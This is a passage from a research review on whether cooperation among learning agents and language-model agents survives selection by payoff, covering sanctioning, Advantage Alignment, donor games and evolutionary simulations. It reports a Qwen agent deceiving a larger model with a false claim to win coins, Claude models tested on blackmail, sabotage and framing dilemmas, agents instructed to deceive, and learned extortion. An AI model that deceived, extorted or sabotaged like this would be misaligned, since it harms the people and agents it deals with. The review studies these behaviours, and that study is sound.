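A deviator could still gain a slight advantage by choosing when to break its agreements. Kramár and colleagues tuned one to wait until breaking an agreement would gain it a lot and the other agents had become too weak to punish it. Against six sanctioning agents, it won 1.0% or 1.7% more often than they did, depending on the kind of agreement. It kept at least 99.7% of its agreements. With the simpler kind, it first broke an agreement in turn 82 on average, in games that lasted about 101 turns.

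An agent that sanctions a deviator also gives up some of its own chance of winning to lower the deviator's. Kramár and colleagues concluded that a population of sanctioning agents was only close to an equilibrium. If the agents kept learning, they might stop punishing or start to break agreements themselves. They remained ready to punish in the experiment because the researchers had programmed them to do so and did not let this change.

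### Training that takes the partner's learning into account

Agents can also learn to retaliate and reward, if they can learn from their training how their behaviour changes what a partner does later. Ordinary training gives them little information about this because it treats the partner as part of an unchanging environment. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained agents over a series of games with the same partner, which updated its strategy after each game. The learning-aware agent remembered the earlier games and learned from its total payoff over the series, so a choice that lowered its payoff in one game could still raise the total by changing the partner's behaviour in the next.

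Meulemans and colleagues first studied memory-one strategies in an infinitely repeated donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. The outcome depended on who trained with whom:

| Training partners | What the learning-aware agents learned |
|---|---|
| Ordinary learners only | To extort: their partners cooperated but got the smaller share |
| Each other, after learning to extort | To cooperate |
| Both ordinary and learning-aware agents, from the start | To cooperate |
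| Learning-aware agents only, from the start | To defect |

An ordinary learner adjusts its behaviour from one game to the next and can be led towards cooperation, so a learning-aware agent gains by extorting it, rewarding it just enough to keep it cooperating. Extortion gains nothing from another learning-aware agent, which doesn't adjust in this way, so cooperation becomes the better choice. Agents that train only with other learning-aware agents never encounter a partner that changes in response to what they do, so they don't learn that reciprocity could lead a partner to cooperate.

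Neural networks with longer memories gave similar results. In a two-player version of Cleanup, the game that Wang and colleagues used, learning-aware agents trained in mixed groups shared the cleaning more equally and froze each other less often than agents trained by other methods.

All of these agents learned from their own payoffs, so their cooperation is payoff-selected, although the designers chose training conditions that would produce it. Their cooperation also depends on having ordinary learners as partners, and the training may drive those learners out. If an operator removed them because the other agents were exploiting them, newly trained agents would no longer have a reason to learn to cooperate.

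Piche and colleagues used a method called Advantage Alignment, which needs no series of games in which the partner visibly learns. An action's advantage is the amount by which its result exceeds what the player could have expected. Ordinary training makes an action more likely if its advantage for the agent is positive. Advantage Alignment uses

A_own + βγ·A_partner·H

instead. A_own and A_partner are the action's advantages for the agent and its partner, and H is the sum of the agent's own earlier advantages in the game, with recent ones counting more. The number β sets the strength of the added term, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1.

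Suppose cooperating has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 3 for its partner. In the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers used β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. If the game has gone well for the agent so far and H = 1, the formula gives −1 + 0.45 × 3 = 0.35, and training makes cooperation more likely. If the game has gone badly and H = −1, it gives −2.35, and training makes cooperation much less likely. The agent learns to cooperate only with partners who have treated it well.

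The formula comes from a model in which the agent maximises its own payoff and the partner tends to choose whatever has worked best for itself. The method does not reward cooperation directly, but Piche and colleagues did choose its settings for their effect on cooperation, picking the smallest β that reliably kept training away from greedy play. Training requires the partner's payoffs, which separate developers might not share, but the finished agent doesn't need them.

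In the prisoner's dilemma, these agents cooperated with each other and with unconditional cooperators. Against a defector, they lost the first round and then defected too. In three test runs with each other, their average payoff was 2.96 per round, where full cooperation gives 3. Without the added term, the average was exactly 1, the payoff for constant mutual defection.

The next table shows what the row agent earned per round from the column agent in Trust-and-Split, averaged over eight seeds.

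| | against summed reward | against Advantage Alignment | against own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | 49.9 | 37.1 | 17.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | 44.9 | 41.6 | 26.2 |
| Own payoff | 50.6 | 30.0 | 27.5 |

A selfish agent could not invade a population of Advantage Alignment agents, because it earns 30.0 against them while they earn 41.6 against each other. In a mixed population, Advantage Alignment agents earn more than selfish ones once they make up about a tenth of the total. Tit-for-tat (TFT) has a similar threshold among defectors, which was one sixth in the earlier example.

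The averages include two runs, out of eight, in which Advantage Alignment ended in greedy play. If those two earned 27.5, the other six averaged about 46 with each other. The failed runs may also account for some of the apparent exploitation of summed-reward agents. If successful Advantage Alignment agents cooperate with unconditional cooperators, the two kinds may earn almost the same, and the cooperators could spread by random drift.

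Results were similar in Split No-Comm. Advantage Alignment agents averaged 109.8 with each other, compared with 82.5 for two defectors. Against a defector, they earned 82.0 and the defector earned 86.5. An unconditional cooperator earned 68.3 and its opponent earned 141.7.

Piche and colleagues also tested whether a new agent could learn to exploit a partner with fixed parameters. They trained a Qwen agent on its own payoff in Trust-and-Split against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model, set to reason only briefly. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen agent began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B. For example, it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and the larger model accepted this. A new agent trained in the same way against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate, because it could not earn more by doing anything else.

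So far the method has worked only with Qwen-2.5 models and pairs of players. All three runs with another model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down and produced malformed text under the same settings.

### New situations and further training

Trained cooperation may not carry over to situations unlike the training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied a related problem by testing Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Training one model on about 10,000 examples of good conduct in similar dilemmas reduced its misconduct rate only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also gave ethical reasons for the conduct reduced it to about 3%.

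Training on near copies of the test did not improve results in separate, broader audits. Other training material generalized much better. Training on conversations in which the user faced a dilemma and the model gave advice matched the best results on the test with a small fraction of the data, and also improved the audit results. Documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about AIs that behave well helped too.

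Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, partly to predict how training will shape a model's alignment. Kutasov and colleagues did not test cooperation in repeated games, where an agent may have to refuse help to a defector and then forgive it.

*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) used repeated games to compare versions of seven families of language models from successive stages of training: after learning to predict text, after learning from example answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played each other for 200 rounds and could see either the last two rounds or the last forty. In the six games with two possible moves, seeing more of the past lowered average cooperation in every version from the two later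 stages. In the symmetric games among these, cooperation in the later versions also fell more steeply, on average, as the loss from cooperating or the reward for defecting grew.

This later training was general, not aimed at cooperation. The difference between its two stages also depended on whether the model made a single decision or played repeatedly, so a model that cooperates when asked once may not keep cooperating over many rounds.

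The most direct test of whether trained cooperation lasts is to train a cooperative model further on its own payoff. Piche and colleagues' first experiment comes close to this test. Their models began with some tendency to cooperate and lost it, much as André and Nolfi's helpful robots stopped helping once selection depended only on food. But nobody had trained the language models to cooperate in these particular games, and the researchers did not go on to train their summed-reward cooperators on individual payoffs.

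The improvements that Kutasov and colleagues achieved lasted through further reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed the model in the same direction. They do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, which reports on AI agents that develop alignment training, did not test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

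The payoffs in Trust-and-Split suggest that if a summed-reward cooperator were then trained on its own payoff, the result would depend on its partner. With others of its kind, it could gain by claiming more coins, and their training would not have taught them to punish it. With a fixed Advantage Alignment partner, claiming more coins would lower its payoff, so it could keep cooperating without learning to retaliate. A later selfish partner could then exploit it.

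## Language-model agents under selection by payoff

A population of language-model agents can evolve while each model's weights stay fixed, if users drop agents that earn little and copy the set-up of those that earn a lot. Several researchers have simulated this with models whose developers had already trained them to be helpful. These experiments come closest to testing whether trained cooperation survives selection by payoff. Their results depend partly on what a new agent inherits, which can be a written strategy, a general instruction or only the choice of model.

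### Strategies passed on as advice

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had 12 copies of one model play a donor game for 12 rounds. Each agent started with 10 units of a resource. In every round the agents met in random pairs, and one agent in each pair could give any share of its units to the other, which received twice that amount. The agents would finish with an average of 30,720 units if they always gave everything, and with their original 10 if nobody gave anything.

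No two agents met twice, so an agent could not repay a favour directly. But a donor saw what share of its own units the recipient had given away in the previous round, what share the recipient's partner in that round had given away in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. Agents could therefore cooperate based on reputation, which biologists call indirect reciprocity.

Vallinder and Hughes ran ten generations of agents, five times for each of three models. All agents were told that their goal was to finish with as many units as possible and that the best half would survive. Each agent wrote a one-sentence strategy before playing. The six agents that ended with the most units then stayed, and six new ones replaced the rest. The new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores as advice and adapted those strategies into their own.

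Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents grew richer on average over the generations, and even they failed to establish cooperation in two of the five runs. In those two runs, the first generation gave away 44% and 47% of its units on average, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the other three. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society has to start above some threshold of generosity for cooperation to take hold. The pattern could also be luck, since even if initial generosity had no effect, there would be a one in ten chance that the two least generous runs were the two that failed.

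GPT-4o agents gave little at first and less later, and their resources declined in all five runs. Several runs with Gemini 1.5 Flash started well and then crashed. In a second version of the game, donors could also spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. This option to punish made the Claude agents richer, although they used it in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini agents used it in 14% of encounters and became much poorer.

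These changes may not be due to selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous, so donations could have risen or fallen even if the survivors had been chosen at random. Vallinder and Hughes did not run a control to test this, but Pilgrim and colleagues included one of this kind in their arithmetic market, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote the agents' instructions. When agents left at random, accuracy still rose from 38% to 67% in 25 rounds, about half the rise seen when the market penalised wrong answers. With only ten runs, the rise in the control could be chance, but it is large enough to show why such a control matters.

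Cooperation based on reputation can break down in the same way as tit-for-tat. Agents that give to everybody can spread by drift among agents that give only to those who have given to others. Vallinder and Hughes point out that more elaborate norms avoid this by requiring agents to refuse those with a bad reputation, without lowering the refusing agent's own reputation. To apply such norms, donors need to know whom the recipient has dealt with. When donors saw only the recipient's last donation, cooperation grew less among Claude agents and did not grow among Gemini agents.

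### Aggressive, cooperative and neutral instructions

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. For each of three kinds of prompt, each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. One prompt described the game in the language of game theory, and another disguised it as a situation such as a trade negotiation. The third asked the model to criticise its first answer and rewrite it. ChatGPT-4o turned the strategies into computer programs, and only these programs played the game.

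Twelve players then evolved by a Moran process. Each player inherited only its attitude (aggressive, cooperative or neutral), and for each match of 1,000 rounds it drew one of the 25 programs written for that attitude. There was no mutation, and a run ended when only one attitude remained. If all attitudes earned the same, each would win in proportion to its initial share, so aggression would win a third of the runs that started with four players of each attitude, and two thirds of the runs that started with eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral players.

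Aggression won only 4% to 19% of the runs with equal starting shares, depending on the model and prompt. With ChatGPT-4o and the game-theory prompt, two cooperative players earned 3.00 per round each, while two aggressive players earned 1.81 each. When an aggressive player met a cooperative one, the aggressive player earned 2.09 and the cooperative player earned 1.55. Aggression was therefore the better choice only against other aggressive players. In the population with eight aggressive players, players of all three attitudes started with almost the same average payoff, about 1.94. Aggression won 66% of those runs, almost exactly the share expected by chance.

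Neutral strategies played almost exactly like cooperative ones. Both usually began by cooperating and then followed something close to TFT. Willis and colleagues suggest that training towards human values gave the models this tendency. But TFT is also famous, so a model may simply have reproduced the best-known answer. Claude often refused to write aggressive strategies when the scenario involved academic researchers hiding findings from a colleague, but not after the experimenters changed the setting to commercial engineering.

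Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models (2.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro), using 500 runs per condition instead of 100. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) then tested four Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1. The table gives the lowest and highest shares of runs that aggression won across the combinations of model and prompt. In the columns with mistakes, each move had a 10% chance of being reversed.

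| Models | Equal shares | Equal shares, mistakes | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4–19% | 15–37% | 35–66% | 41–63% |
| Four newer US models | 2–27% | 14–40% | 12–65% | 52–77% |
| Four Chinese models | 1–23% | 25–44% | 17–70% | 55–80% |

Without mistakes, aggression did worse than chance in almost every case. Neither a model's date nor its country of origin made a clear difference. With the game-theory prompt and equal starting shares, aggression won an average of 5% of runs for US models and 5% for Chinese models, with individual models ranging from 1% to 14%.

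The cooperative and neutral attitudes play so similarly that a win by one over the other means much less. Cooperative players won most often in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt in the first of these studies, but in only 6 of 12 for the Chinese models. That count rose to 9 when Zúñiga Bolívar had a different model write the programs for a tenth of the Chinese models' strategies, while aggression's share changed by at most four percentage points.

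Self-criticism made the aggressive attitude more likely to win. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 players started with an aggressive majority, the aggressive attitude won 12% of runs with the game-theory prompt and 59% after the model had criticised and rewritten its strategies. But the rewritten aggressive strategies earned 2.43 per round from each other, compared with 1.00 before, so they must have cooperated often. Cooperation therefore does not always collapse when the aggressive attitude wins.

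### The effect of mistakes

When the starting shares were equal, mistakes increased aggression's share of wins for all eight newer models and all three prompts. Willis and colleagues had seen the same with the two older models. Their explanation is that when mistakes are possible, a player can't be sure that a partner's sudden defection was deliberate. Retaliation may then punish an accident, but a player who retaliates less is easier to exploit.

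Mistakes probably caused part of the increase simply by bringing the payoffs of the different attitudes closer together, which gives chance more influence on who wins. With the game-theory prompt, two cooperative Claude 3.5 Sonnet players earned 2.99 per round without mistakes and 2.07 with them. Aggressive players still earned less than the others against every kind of opponent, but they won 15% of runs with mistakes, up from 4% without them and closer to the one-third expected by chance.

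For some of the Chinese models, aggression won more often than chance would explain. With mistakes and equal starting shares, it won more than a third of the runs in seven of 12 combinations, although in two of these the excess was too small to mean much. With Qwen3-Max and the game-theory prompt, it won 44% of runs with mistakes and 1% without them. A 10% error rate is high, since it makes at least one of the two moves wrong in 19% of rounds. These results show that the models' strategies can depend heavily on error-free play, but not how they would do if mistakes were rare.

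### Large anonymous groups

Retaliation is harder in groups, because an agent that stops cooperating hurts cooperators and defectors alike. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who each chose Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini and told it to be either collective or selfish. The models had written 512 strategies for each attitude in each of three games, and each user's agent played one of these, chosen at random.

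Each game lasted 20 rounds, and agents saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. In the public goods game, contributions were doubled and shared among the whole group. In the collective risk game, everyone received a benefit if at least half the group contributed. In the third game, agents harvested a shared resource that recovered only if enough of them held back.

After four games, each user used pairwise comparison with a randomly chosen user to decide whether to copy that user's model and attitude. The researchers scaled payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 and set the selection strength w to 1, so even the largest possible payoff difference led to copying only 73% of the time. A user's model and attitude also each had a 0.25% chance of changing at random. The researchers ran each simulation 100 times, for 2,000 generations each time.

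The next table gives averages over the last 100 generations. Welfare is 0% for the lowest total payoff a group could get and 100% for the highest.

| Game | Group size | Collective users | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 4 | 56% | 91% |
| Shared resource | 64 | 19% | 15% |

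Selfish users dominated all three games in groups of 64. In the collective risk game, a group in which nobody contributed would have 24% welfare, so the 23% in the table amounts to a complete failure to cooperate.

Even the results for groups of four only weakly support collective instructions. If payoffs had no effect, random changes would leave half the users with collective instructions on average. The share was higher than half only in the shared resource game, and only slightly.

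The researchers attribute the better results in small groups to chance differences between groups. A group of four sometimes contains only collective agents, which then do very well together. But when the researchers checked this by running 16 games per generation instead of four, which should average out such lucky groupings, the share of collective users hardly changed. Another possible reason, at least in the public goods game, is that contributors lose more in larger groups. A contributor gives up 1 and gets back 2 divided by the size of the group, for a net loss of 0.5 in a group of four and about 0.97 in a group of 64.

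A model's own tendencies could still affect outcomes after selfish instructions had spread. Gemini's selfish strategies were more likely to open with cooperation than those of the other two models. In the shared resource game with groups of four, 84% of users ended up with Gemini, about half of them with selfish instructions, and welfare was the highest of any condition. In groups of 64, selection instead favoured GPT-5.4 Mini's selfish strategies, which reached 65% of users in the public goods game and 80% in the collective risk game.

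GPT-5.4 Mini had been among the models least prone to aggressive takeovers in Zúñiga Bolívar's two-player games. Aggressive strategies won only 2% to 12% of its runs with equal starting shares and no mistakes. In those games, a player faced one partner for 1,000 rounds and could respond to everything that partner did. The same model's strategies can therefore support cooperation in one setting and help end it in another.

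### Repetition, mediators and contracts

*CoopEval* tested how rules affect selection among models. It compared six competitors: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers told every model to maximise its own points and measured what each earned from every combination of partners in four social dilemmas. They then used the replicator equation to calculate how the models' shares of the population would change over 1,000 steps. In this calculation, a new agent inherits only the choice of model.

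In single-round games with no further rules, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Any cooperative tendencies from training therefore had little effect on them once they were told to maximise points, even before selection began.

The researchers then added one of three rules. Under repetition, partners met again with δ = 0.8 and saw the last three rounds. Under mediation, agents could delegate their decision to a mediator whose plan everyone knew in advance, for instance to cooperate only if all agents had delegated. Under contracts, agents could agree on payments that depended on each agent's actions. The agents proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts. On the scale below, 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

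| Rule | Average with equal shares | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection thus reduced the little cooperation that occurred without further rules and made cooperation almost complete under each of the three rules. When cooperation brings higher payoffs, models that fail to achieve it earn less and become less common, so the remaining models meet better partners. In a public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B had the second-highest payoff at the start and the second-lowest at the end. The two Gemini models had the highest payoffs overall under these rules.

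The cooperation was probably strategic. When the researchers analysed the models' written reasoning, the most common justifications were maximising the agent's own payoff and playing an equilibrium. Agents that cooperate for these reasons adapt to the rules, so they stop cooperating when the rules no longer reward it.

Under contracts, Claude was sometimes too generous to GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, which occasionally defected. The problem usually went away as those two models declined. Generosity lowers payoffs only slightly in a population without exploiters, but the calculation included only six models, so it did not test whether a new exploiter could then take advantage of that generosity.

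*CoopEval* also tested rules based on reputation but could not calculate the effect of selection under them. With equal shares of the six models, the average was 0.32 when agents saw a partner's past interactions and 0.23 when they also saw those of its earlier partners. More information went with less cooperation, whereas in Vallinder and Hughes's experiment it went with more. The models and games differed, so the two results do not settle whether reputation helps language models cooperate. The models in *CoopEval* did use reputation poorly, cooperating less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

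### Programs that can read each other

Agents can also check a partner's intentions if they can read its program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had the model Kimi K2 write programs that received the opponent's source code before playing. The agents played ten matches and could rewrite their programs after each. Some had instructions only to maximise their payoff, some to maximise it without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped.

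The researchers used the average payoffs between these types in the replicator equation, so a new agent inherits an objective. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable. In the Coin Game, players move around a grid collecting coins, and a player loses points when the other takes coins of its colour. Agents that only maximised their payoff took over this game from every starting mixture.

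Many of the cooperative agents' revisions defended against something in the opponent's previous program. The deceptive agents tried to exploit others more often, but gained little by it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler over time as agents settled on reciprocal strategies similar to tit-for-tat. A stable population of deceptive agents may therefore have cooperated much of the time, so knowing their objective is not enough to tell whether cooperation had collapsed.

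### Opposite results

Two other simulations from 2025 also had opposite outcomes. In a study of punishment, defectors took over by the second iteration when the set-up specified no punishment. In a simulation of hunter-gatherers, selection worked against selfish agents over 20 runs. Like the results for group size and for *CoopEval*'s rules, this contrast suggests that the conditions of the game matter at least as much as the use of language models.

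Models' current play is also a poor guide to what selection would favour. In pairwise comparison, multiplying all payoffs by ten has the same effect as making selection ten times as strong. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) used this to calculate a baseline in which unconditional defectors (ALLD) spread as the stakes rise. For the study's five language models combined, the share of play that resembled ALLD fell as the stakes rose. The models' response to higher stakes came from their training, and the study did not remove models that earned less as a result.

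### What selection was able to change

In most of these experiments, the slow loss of retaliation that ends cooperation in older simulations could not have happened.

| Study | What a new agent inherits | Duration | Source of new variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | Written strategies, as advice | 10 generations | A model rewrites the advice |
| Willis and colleagues (2025) and Zúñiga Bolívar | An attitude | Until one attitude is left | None |
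| Willis and colleagues (2026) | A model and an attitude | 2,000 generations | Random changes of model or attitude |
| *CoopEval* | A model | 1,000 steps | None |
| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | An objective | Until shares settle | None |

The Moran processes stop when one attitude has taken over the population, so they measure which attitude wins the first contest and can't show aggression returning after retaliators have become rare. They can also be very short. One run in Willis and colleagues' 2025 paper ended after 29 replacements among 12 players, an average of fewer than three per place.

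The 2026 simulations of 512 users ran long enough for drift, but drift could not act on individual strategies because users did not copy them. A user who copied a successful neighbour took on the neighbour's model and attitude, then drew a new strategy from a fixed collection. So if one of the collective strategies cooperated unconditionally, it could not become more common than the others in its collection. Repeated cycles would also not be visible in the published averages, which combine 100 runs that could each have been at a different stage.

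The replicator equation leaves out drift. *CoopEval* and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner could therefore identify which existing types would win, but not whether the winners would later lose their defences.

Only Vallinder and Hughes let the text of a strategy change from one generation to the next, so a refusal to help free riders could disappear. Ten generations leave little time for this, because a neutral variant that takes over a Wright–Fisher population of 12 needs about 23 generations on average. The crashes among Gemini agents look like collapses, but Vallinder and Hughes did not establish whether the agents had first become too generous or had just written less cooperative strategies.

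A language model also differs from random mutation in ways that could help or harm cooperation. A model that can identify the purpose of a rule against helping free riders might keep the rule, or restore it after an earlier agent dropped it. It might also omit the rule as unnecessary after many generations in which no agent had broken it.

A longer version of the donor game could distinguish these possibilities. Experimenters could let strategies change for hundreds of generations, replace agents at random in a control group, and regularly test copies of the agents against a free rider outside the population. This should now be affordable, since ten generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost Vallinder and Hughes $10.21, and a thousand at the same price would cost about $1,000.
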